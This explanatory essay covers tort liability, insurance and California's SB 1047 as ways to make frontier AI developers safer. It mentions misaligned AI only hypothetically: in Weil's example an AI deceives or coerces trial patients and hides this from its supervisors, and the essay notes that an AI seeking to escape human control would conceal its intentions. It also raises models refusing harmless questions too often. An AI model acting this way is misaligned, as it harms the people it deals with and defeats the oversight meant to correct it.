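# Liability and insurance as tools for making AI developers safer, 2023–2025

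## How liability and insurance can change a company's behaviour

AI liability is the legal responsibility of those who build or use AI systems for harm those systems cause to others. Between 2023 and 2025, lawyers, legislators and entrepreneurs, most of them in the United States, proposed using it to make AI safer. A developer that must pay for accidents, or buy insurance against them, has a financial reason to prevent them. The proposals mainly concern frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

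An AI developer can profit from a risk while the losses fall on other people. A developer that releases a powerful model a few months early gains customers and revenue. If a criminal then uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear the loss, although they neither made the decision nor profited from it. Economists call a loss that falls on people outside a transaction a negative externality. A company that ignores such losses will take risks that are not worth taking once everyone's losses are counted.

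Tort liability is a legal duty, outside contract and criminal law, to pay for harm wrongfully caused to someone else. It makes the company bear the cost of the harm it wrongfully causes. Payment comes after the harm, but a company that expects to pay has a reason to test a model for longer or postpone its release. US tort law already covers AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty of care to the people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Judges have made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version.

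### What a plaintiff must prove

The ordinary route to compensation is negligence: liability that depends on proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. It is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets out what the injured person, the plaintiff, has to show, each point as more likely than not:

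- Duty: the developer owed the plaintiff reasonable care.
- Breach: the developer took less care than a reasonably prudent developer would have taken.
- Causation: the harm would not have happened without the breach, and was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered an injury that courts recognise. A reckless release that hurts nobody gives nobody a claim.

The duty of care requirement in negligence law rarely blocks claims for bodily injury or property loss, but it can defeat claims for purely financial or emotional harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a consumer because its developer was careless. Under existing doctrine, the consumer would probably have no negligence claim against the developer.

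Breach is harder to prove for an AI model than for a car, because AI engineers have few settled practices against which a jury could judge a developer. Choi notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology concedes in its risk framework that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks. A developer that follows industry custom can still be found negligent, since a whole industry can be careless, but the plaintiff must persuade a jury that a better practice was available.

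It is also unclear how much of a developer's conduct a court will examine. In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil, a law professor who has proposed using tort law against catastrophic AI risk, compares the question to a road accident case. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver needed such a large vehicle. By analogy, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Ramakrishnan thinks Weil reads the law too narrowly. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug at all, if it knew or should have known that the drug was too harmful for anyone to use. That precedent shows that courts can question the decision to release a product, but it helps less with a model that is useful to millions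 of people and dangerous in the hands of a few.

Causation can also be hard to prove. If a developer skips a round of safety tests and its model's advice later injures someone, the plaintiff has to show that the tests would have revealed the fault and that the developer would then have repaired or withheld the model. Engineers often cannot trace a fault through a model, so the link between the skipped tests and the injury may remain a guess. Evidence can be even scarcer when someone deliberately misuses a model. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a person whose bank password has been stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model.

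Courts have eased the burden of proving causation before. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be similarly lenient with plaintiffs in AI cases, at least where there is strong evidence of carelessness.

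The first suits against chatbot makers are a partial test of liability for AI developers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which followed a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida declined to dismiss the case in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The estate of Adam Raine, another teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed a model to market over the objections of safety staff. OpenAI contests both breach and causation, saying that it tested the model thoroughly and that Raine was already mentally ill. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group, announced three more suits against OpenAI on October 16. The plaintiffs in these cases know which model was involved, whereas the victims of an anonymous cyberattack would not.

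### Strict liability and punitive damages

Some activities carry strict liability, which means the defendant is liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In the textbook example, a contractor blasting rock has to pay if a fragment hits a passer-by, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that remain very risky even when done carefully. The plaintiff still has to prove causation and damage, but not breach of a duty of care.

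Under strict liability, a contractor who must pay for every injury has a reason to consider whether to blast at all, as well as how to blast carefully. Economists call the first decision the activity level and the second the level of care. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability may lead an AI developer to hold back a model that would do more good than harm, because the developer would pay for all of the harm but collect only part of the benefit to society. A court that applies the negligence standard can take such benefits into account.

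It is not yet clear whether US courts will class frontier AI, like the use of dynamite, as an abnormally dangerous activity. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this conceivable, but note that judges rarely add to the list of such activities and usually decline to apply the rule to the maker of a dangerous object once it has left the maker's hands. Product liability, the law on defective goods, is strict in parts, but courts have not settled whether software is a product.

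Under either rule, courts usually award compensatory damages, which compensate the plaintiff for the harm suffered. A court can add punitive damages, meant to punish or deter, when the defendant acted with an evil motive or with reckless indifference to others. A developer that released a model it knew was dangerous is an obvious candidate for punitive damages.

That prospect can also work against safety. If a company tests its model and records the results, a plaintiff may later use those records to show that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that a self-interested developer may therefore prefer not to test. It may even prefer the riskier option of publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computers. The developer then keeps no record of how people use the model, and a crime victim will struggle to show that the model was involved. Under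 a negligence rule, though, the riskier release could itself count as carelessness.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A plaintiff who wins can collect only what the defendant has. A company is judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than it can pay, and the excess does not deter it. Shavell gave the classic analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), observing that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

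The same arithmetic applies to a large company. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm, probability multiplied by size, is $1 billion. The developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and other people bear the remaining $900 million. An extra safeguard that cost $80 million and halved the risk would spare society $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million, so a developer that considers only its own losses would not buy it.

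Shavell put this in general form. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, *L* the loss and *y* the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)L*. If *y* is smaller than *L*, a risk-neutral company under strict liability minimises *x* + *p(x)y* instead, so it takes too little care. If *y* is small enough, it takes none.

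A negligence rule works better here, even though strict liability looks tougher. Suppose courts would treat the $80 million safeguard as reasonable care. A developer that buys it would then owe nothing if the accident happened, so it would spend $80 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. If the safeguard cost $120 million, the developer would refuse it even under a negligence rule, though society would still gain from it. The rule's advantage also depends on judges and juries recognising the right precaution, which the lack of settled practices makes difficult.

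Ramakrishnan extends the point to the size of a disaster. Suppose a developer can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. One catastrophe would destroy $1 trillion of property and the other $5 trillion, but the more dangerous release earns more. Under strict liability, a developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything in either catastrophe, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might help persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

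The larger the disaster, the more AI companies would be judgment-proof. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably go bankrupt, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic survived would depend on investors putting in more money. These judgements are based on finances in mid-2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have grown a great deal since. That growth hardly matters in the worst cases, because the damages could ruin even the richest developer.

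### How a liability policy works

A company can pass part of its liability to an insurer. Insurers' terms matter because, by some estimates that Trout cites, liability insurers pay 90% of all the money tort victims receive.

A company applying for insurance describes its business, its safety measures and any past claims. In the next step, called underwriting, the insurer assesses the risk and decides whether to cover it, at what price (the premium) and on what conditions. If the insurer expects a 2% chance of a $5 million claim in the coming year, it needs $100,000 to cover claims on average, and it adds its costs and a profit.

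An insurance policy limits what the insurer will pay, usually with one limit for each claim and another for the whole policy period. In Trout's example, a technology company has a limit of $5 million per claim, and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. Because all the lawsuits arise from one event, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total, and the company pays the rest. The policy also contains exclusions, which are clauses that remove certain kinds of loss from the cover. According to Trout, nearly all existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

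If someone sues the company, it files a claim with its insurer. The insurer investigates and, if the policy applies, pays the settlement or judgment up to its limit. The insurer can refuse to pay if an exclusion applies or if the company broke the policy's terms. Where the wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy enough insurance. At a price that only just covers expected claims, the developer in the example above would pay $1 billion for full cover against its $100 billion accident, but would avoid an expected loss of only $100 million. The other $900 million would protect other people. Shavell concluded that companies with few assets relative to the harm they might cause will often buy no cover, which is why some scholars want to make it compulsory.

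### What insurance does to care

Insurance can make a company less careful. If the premium is fixed and the insurer pays for every accident, money spent on preventing accidents brings the company almost nothing. Economists call this weaker incentive moral hazard. Insurers lose money by it and have developed several defences:

- A deductible leaves the first part of every loss with the company.
- A risk-based premium rises for careless customers and falls for careful ones.
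- Inspections and monitoring show the insurer how the company behaves during the policy period.
- An insurer can demand certain safety measures as a condition of cover, and refuse cover to a company that will not adopt them.

Whether these defences work depends largely on what an insurer can observe. Shavell contrasted safety devices, which an inspector can check easily, with the training of a nuclear plant's operators, which an outsider finds hard to judge. Insured companies take proper care if insurers can observe and price that care; otherwise, cover may increase overall risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found the same pattern where the law requires companies to insure.

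Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers reduce harm through the prices they charge, the inspections they carry out and the conditions they set for those they insure. In a December 2025 article, Trout proposes a model of when this succeeds. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial stake in the answer, but states that AIUC did not fund the research.

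Trout's model starts from an ideal case in which liability alone leads every company to take the right amount of care. It then adds factors that move real companies away from that level, such as judgment-proofness, races for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout. Insurance is added last and has two opposing effects. Moral hazard reduces care, especially when the policy limit is high, while the insurer's efforts to prevent losses increase it. Trout calls the result a net regulatory effect if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and a net moral hazard effect if they don't. Insurance can therefore improve care only where something else has already distorted it.

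Trout attaches no numbers to these forces, so the model can be used to sort cases but not to predict how much safer insurance would make an AI company. The evidence from other industries is mixed. US car insurers jointly paid for a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, and Trout cites research on environmental damage as evidence that compulsory cover can improve outcomes. But the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz have collected examples of insurers underpricing risks to win customers or encouraging box-ticking that helped policyholders avoid liability.

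When an insurer refuses cover, it can reduce accidents by ending an activity that people value. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* describes how American judges greatly expanded liability in the middle of the twentieth century, expecting insurers to carry the cost. Malpractice premiums later rose by 30% a year for a time, and some towns could not obtain insurance, so they closed recreation programmes and removed diving boards from pools. The essay does not separate the effect of liability from other causes of the price rises.

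Trout expects insurers to make the most difference to rare and very large AI accidents that injure people who are not the developer's customers. Careless developers already risk losing customers if their products do harm, but injured people who aren't customers can't apply that pressure. Standard policies tend to exclude these accidents, however, and Trout does not expect insurers to start covering them unless governments intervene.

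## Gabriel Weil's proposal for catastrophic AI risk

Gabriel Weil proposes changing tort law so that it can deter AI disasters too large for any company to pay for. Weil calls the risk of such a disaster an uninsurable risk, because no court could collect the damages. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, combines three measures:

- Developers who train or deploy certain advanced AI systems would face strict liability.
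- When such a system causes a smaller harm that suggests a catastrophe could have happened instead, the developer would also pay punitive damages for the risk of catastrophe. Weil calls these cases near misses or warning shots.
- Developers would have to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their systems.

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested something similar in a blog post on "foom liability" ("foom" is slang for an AI that rapidly improves itself). Hanson would check an accident against a list of ways AI could kill everyone, and raise the punitive damages by a fixed formula for each match. When Filan (2024) asked Weil to compare the two schemes in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil replied that Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but that many items on the list have no yes-or-no answer and do not deserve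 equal weight. Weil's own formula is meant to measure the size of the risk directly.

### Strict liability for dangerous AI

Courts could take the first step without new legislation, by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, argues that training and deploying systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties could qualify. Plaintiffs would then no longer have to prove a breach of the duty of care.

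Ramakrishnan sees trouble with both parts of the test. Dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many developers, and the more common they become, the weaker the case for strict liability. It is also unclear which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid on its own might count, but courts would also have to decide about models that merely find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Ramakrishnan thinks they could only do so by considering how risky each model was and how much caution its release required, as they already do in negligence cases. Weil told Filan that courts are currently unlikely to class any software development as abnormally dangerous, but he considers doing so a modest change.

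If one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells the result, Weil would apply strict liability to each company whose own step was abnormally dangerous, and negligence to the others. In most states the plaintiff could collect the whole judgment from any one of the liable companies, which could then seek contributions from the rest.

In 2025, the Rhode Island General Assembly considered a milder version of Weil's proposal. The bills, which Weil endorsed, would make developers liable when their systems harm people who are not users. A developer would escape liability if the user caused the harm intentionally or carelessly, or if the system met the standard of care expected of a human doing the same task. The second defence is a kind of negligence test, applied to the system's behaviour instead of the developer's.

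A July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would go further by applying strict liability to developers of the most powerful systems if those systems cause catastrophic harm. But a developer is least able to pay after a catastrophe, a problem Weil's second measure addresses.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug makes the participants ill, and they sue. The system was misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its developers and users did not intend, but it revealed this in a way that hurt only a limited number of people. Another misaligned system might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The developer could not have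 been sure beforehand which kind it was releasing.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, proposes this formula for the punitive damages in such a case:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the expected uninsurable harm, added up over all the possible catastrophes.
- CP is the plaintiff's compensatory damages.
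- CT is the total expected harm from the developer's conduct that courts can compensate.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. It measures how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

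The first fraction divides N among the plaintiffs in proportion to their injuries. The second gives more to those whose injuries are closely linked to the catastrophe. Suppose a system injures some patients by deceiving them and others through simple dosing errors, and the two groups suffer equal harm. If the elasticity is 0.8 for deception and 0.2 for dosing errors, the average is 0.5, so a deceived patient would receive 1.6 times the basic share and a misdosed patient 0.4 times.

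Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives a numerical example based on the clinical trial. One hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so CT is $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so N is $2 billion. All the patients suffered the same kind of injury, so the elasticities cancel out. Each patient suffered 1% of the compensable harm and therefore receives 1% of N, or $20 million, in punitive damages, 200 times the compensation. Because the aim is to deter developers, not enrich plaintiffs, Weil's original paper also considers paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund.

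### Expected harm and actual harm

Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system has actually done, since the developer will presumably withdraw the system once the problem is known. The two figures are the same if the near miss was certain to happen, as is implicit in the clinical-trial numbers, but they can differ greatly if it was not.

The following calculation is not Weil's. Suppose that deploying the system carried only a 10% chance of the near miss, while the other numbers stay the same:

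| | CT as actual harm | CT as expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| CT | $10 million | $1 million |
| Punitive award per patient | $20 million | $200 million |
| Total punitive award | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected punitive payment before deployment | $200 million | $2 billion |

If the court uses actual harm, the developer expects to pay only a tenth of N and still has too little reason to be careful. Using expected harm raises the expected payment to the full $2 billion, but this requires a $20 billion award, which may itself be uncollectable. Weil told Filan that current liability policies cover at most around $10 billion.

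The same limit follows from a rule of thumb in Weil's magazine essay on AI liability. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, the multiple falls to ten. In the example above, a near miss is 50 times as likely as a catastrophe, so with $10 billion of cover, punitive damages could account for a $500 billion catastrophe, half the size of the one the developer risked. The proposal works best when near misses are common, though it could also work with rarer ones if the developer had enough money of its own to pay the larger damages.

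### Legal and practical obstacles

Existing law on punitive damages is a serious obstacle. Few victims of an AI accident could prove the malice or recklessness that courts require. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also rejected a punitive award 145 times the compensation, and indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. At nine times their compensation, the patients in the clinical trial could collect $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of N.

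Weil replies that the main purpose of punitive damages is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not deter, which does not depend on malice. Shavell and his fellow law-and-economics scholar Polinsky had argued that punitive damages should make up for the cases in which a wrongdoer escapes paying. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, that victim should receive damages of ten times the harm. Courts have not adopted their approach, and Weil admitted to Filan that they are unlikely to adopt his version for AI either.

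Weil considers legislation more promising. A state could drop the malice requirement by statute, and a clear statute might partly address the Supreme Court's concern about fairness by warning developers in advance. But the Court might still reject a multiple of 200. Weil also concedes that when legislatures reform tort law, they almost always limit liability. That could change if the public demanded strong action on AI, since making developers pay for harm is less drastic than banning their work.

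Someone also has to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, then test whether the system is capable of each one and, if so, how likely it is to do it. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum figure for N, since evaluators may overlook some dangers. The estimate must reflect what a reasonable developer could have known before release, but a jury that has just heard how a system deceived its patients may find it hard to ignore what happened later.

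In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can claim for what the victim's life was worth to the victim. Taken literally, this rule would put the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero. Weil doubts that courts would go that far, but he wants state legislatures to change the rule, perhaps by adopting the value of about $10 million per life that US regulators use.

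Weil argues that juries need not be precise, as long as their awards are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But there may be very few cases, and the sums depend heavily on estimates of small probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.02%, the sum is either $2 billion or $200 million. Weil's better reply is that regulators face the same uncertainty when they decide how strict to be, and they must decide before any system has failed.

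Some catastrophes may come without any near miss. A capable AI system that wants to escape human control has good reason to hide its intentions until it can succeed. Weil expects that some systems would fail earlier, through short-sightedness or a botched attempt, and notes that developers only need to expect near misses for the threat of punitive damages to work. If developers are confident that near misses are very unlikely, however, the threat will not restrain them. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that liability would then fail to control the risk.

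Developers might also prevent the near misses and leave the larger danger in place. Weil intends the formula to stop this, since a precaution that lowers CT but not N should reduce the developer's expected compensatory payments but not its punitive ones. Whether it does depends on which definition of CT the court uses. Suppose the developer of the clinical-trial system cuts the chance of a near miss from 10% to 5%, while the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.2%. If the court uses actual harm, the expected punitive payment falls from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer profits from a change that doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the court uses expected harm, the award doubles to $40 billion and the expected payment stays the same, provided the developer can pay.

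When a reader raised this objection, Weil replied that courts should give heavy weight to elasticity. That would help direct money towards the most relevant cases. But the formula compares each plaintiff's elasticity only with the average, so the weight changes each plaintiff's share of the total but not the total itself.

### Tort law or regulation

Even if Weil's proposal worked, liability might not be the best primary tool. Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI, and then to supplement regulation. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most end in settlements, which set no precedent. Liability also relies on developers to judge their own risks sensibly. The developer that most underestimates the danger may release its models fastest, whereas a regulator can require the same precautions of every developer.

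Weil wants AI policy to centre on liability rather than regulation. A regulator has to know how large a risk is and what to do about it, but nobody yet knows which rules would make very capable AI safe. Strict liability leaves that problem to the developers, who have most of the expertise, and rewards them for finding new precautions, whereas a negligence rule mostly rewards them for following established ones. Weil would have legislators set the liability rules in advance to avoid the delays of litigation.

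Van der Merwe and colleagues also share Ramakrishnan's worry that strict liability would hold back useful AI. Weil answers that governments can subsidise AI's wider benefits directly, but Ramakrishnan finds this too crude. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses a model's answer about safe doses of a common medicine for self-harm, it will make the model refuse such questions too often. A general subsidy for AI development would not change that. A subsidy for each useful answer might, but it would be very hard to run.

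Ramakrishnan would extend negligence law in two ways. Developers would have a duty to take care that their models do not cause financial or emotional harm through acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them. Courts would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. These changes would probably help the patients in Weil's clinical trial, whose recruiter behaved like a fraudster. They would not make a developer pay for a catastrophe that did not happen. Ramakrishnan relies on regulation for that and considers it urgent, partly because liability can discourage testing.

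Weil accepts that regulation and public spending have a role where liability is weak. Safety research benefits every developer, so each has an incentive to leave it to others, and prizes or grants could help. Nobody can sue a developer for publishing research that leads its rivals to rush. Developers might move to countries with weaker liability, and damages would do little to deter governments that build AI themselves. These limits weaken the case for tort law as the main policy tool, but regulators would struggle with several of the same problems.

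### Compulsory insurance

Weil's third measure combines liability with regulation. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the amount of liability insurance its developer must carry. The developer could release the system only if an insurer was willing to provide that coverage at an affordable price, or if its investors put up enough capital to bear the loss. Weil argues that this would add a "more cautious decision-maker". A developer that dismissed the danger, or did not expect any near misses, would still have to persuade an insurer that did not share its optimism. It would also start paying for the risk immediately through its premiums.

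No insurer can cover the largest risks, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers may be unable to price disasters that have never happened. Requiring $1 trillion of cover would amount to a ban for almost any developer. If a regulator required only $10 billion, the insurer would have no financial reason to care whether a disaster cost $20 billion or $1 trillion. Weil would therefore combine compulsory insurance with punitive damages. In the interview with Filan, he suggested that courts start with a low estimate of what is insurable. If a developer showed that it could buy $100 billion of cover, compensatory damages would deal with risks up to that amount, and punitive damages with risks above it.

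The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a US precedent for compulsory insurance. It requires operators of nuclear plants to insure themselves but limits their liability, so the public bears most of the cost of an accident that exceeds the limit. Weil rejects this model for AI because a cap removes the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, though it makes sense if the main goal is to guarantee some compensation. Regulators can make up for the lost incentive at nuclear plants because they know how to make a plant safe, but they have no comparable knowledge about frontier AI.

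Friedman's proposal for "shared residual liability" would instead make the other frontier developers cover whatever one developer could not pay after a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to watch one another.

Trout favours an insurance mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and leaves routine ones to the ordinary market. It would also encourage developers to use a specialised insurer or to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, and AI developers would know better than most insurers what to inspect. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because no outsider would then share the loss.

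The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are more sceptical. In August 2025 they argued from the history of cyber insurance that insurers are unlikely to make AI much safer. Cyber insurers have many claims to study, yet they have struggled to learn which safeguards prevent attacks and have done little to improve their customers' security. Insurers of catastrophic AI risk would have almost no claims to learn from. A mutual could draw on its members' technical knowledge, but it would still have to set premiums for a kind of disaster that has never occurred.

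## The liability clauses of California's SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and allowed the state's Attorney General to sue those who did not. It based liability on negligence, whereas Weil favours strict liability. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

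### Whom the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered companies that spent over $10 million on large-scale further training of such a model. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators. The bill therefore targeted the next generation of models.

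Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
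- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere.

The bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, setting out its safeguards and tests, before training a model. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess the danger and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

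These duties would have reduced two weaknesses of ordinary tort law. Ramakrishnan fears that developers will avoid testing so they don't create evidence against themselves, but under SB 1047 failing to test would itself have been a violation. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to ensure that critical harms could be traced to their models, which would have made causation easier to prove.

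### What the Attorney General could recover

Section 22606 let the Attorney General sue for a violation and ask a court for:

- a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations
- monetary damages, with no stated limit
- punitive damages under section 3294 of California's Civil Code
- an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it
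- legal costs and any other relief the court thought appropriate.

For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the penalty was capped at $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. If the first violation led to $500 million of damage, the penalty would equal at most 4% of the loss, so damages would have to provide most of the deterrence. Victims could not sue under section 22606 themselves, but the bill left their ordinary negligence claims intact. An earlier version directed damages to the people harmed, but the final text did not specify who would receive them.

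A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered four factors: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive, so matching rivals' protocols would not have guaranteed a finding of reasonable care.

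Two further clauses were meant to stop developers from escaping payment. One would have barred a developer from using its terms of service to pass its liability to customers, for example by making them reimburse any damages it had to pay. The developer could still have bought insurance, because the clause covered only liability shifted in exchange for access to a model, and an insurer takes on liability in exchange for a premium.

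The other clause dealt with companies that deliberately make themselves judgment-proof, as when a wealthy company puts its riskiest model into a subsidiary with few assets. A court could make all the companies in the group liable for the full amount if they had deliberately and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid liability, and if this would prevent the state from collecting. The clause would not have helped if the whole group lacked the money to pay.

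### Punitive damages compared with Weil's proposal

Section 3294 allows punitive damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. A developer might be liable for punitive damages if it released a model after its own tests had shown serious danger, but carelessly overlooking the danger would not be enough.

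Weil gives the example of an AI system that deceives 100 patients into joining a risky drug trial and causes $10 million of harm. His formula would require $2 billion in punitive damages, without any proof of malice. SB 1047 could also have applied to this near miss, even though the harm was far below $500 million, because it allowed a penalty if a developer's failure to take the required precautions against critical harm caused any bodily injury or property damage. But the state could have won punitive damages only by proving malice, oppression or fraud, and the bill did not tell courts to base the award on the catastrophe that might have happened.

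In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) welcomed the addition of punitive damages to an earlier version of the bill because they could punish a developer before its system caused a catastrophe. He objected that the clause did not specify when courts should award them or how large they should be. The legislature later specified when by citing section 3294, which brought in the malice requirement that Weil wants to remove.

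### How the text changed

The bill went through ten rounds of amendment. The most important changes to liability came in August, as a comparison of the versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows:

| | Text of July 3 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
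| Civil penalties for developers | Any violation from 2026 | Violations that cause injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety |
| Injunctions | Only if the model has caused such harm or poses an imminent threat | No such condition |
| Yearly report on compliance | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, supervised by a new board |

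The bill's original standard, "reasonable assurance", focused on whether the developer's safety protocol would work, though it did not require certainty. Its replacement, "reasonable care", is the standard used in negligence law and concerns how the developer behaved. The change made the bill more predictable for lawyers, but it also meant a developer could comply fully and still produce a dangerous model.

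### Anthropic's two letters

Many of the August changes followed requests from Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated. In a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement," which would have let the state seek large penalties from a developer whose precautions the state considered inadequate, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a product launch for the first time had exposed many ambiguities.

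Anthropic proposed a system based on deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what to put in it. Before any harm occurred, the state would intervene mainly if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If weaknesses in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted developers with laptop manufacturers. A court would not blame a manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer cannot prevent such misuse, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help.

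Anthropic saw it as an advantage that people who doubted the risks could choose not to guard against them, "at their own peril", though a catastrophe would also endanger everyone else. Its proposal did not include punitive damages for near misses or compulsory insurance, the two measures Weil proposed to address damages too large for a developer to pay.

Legislators accepted part of the plan. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, removed the threat of perjury charges, restricted penalties and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the rules requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers.

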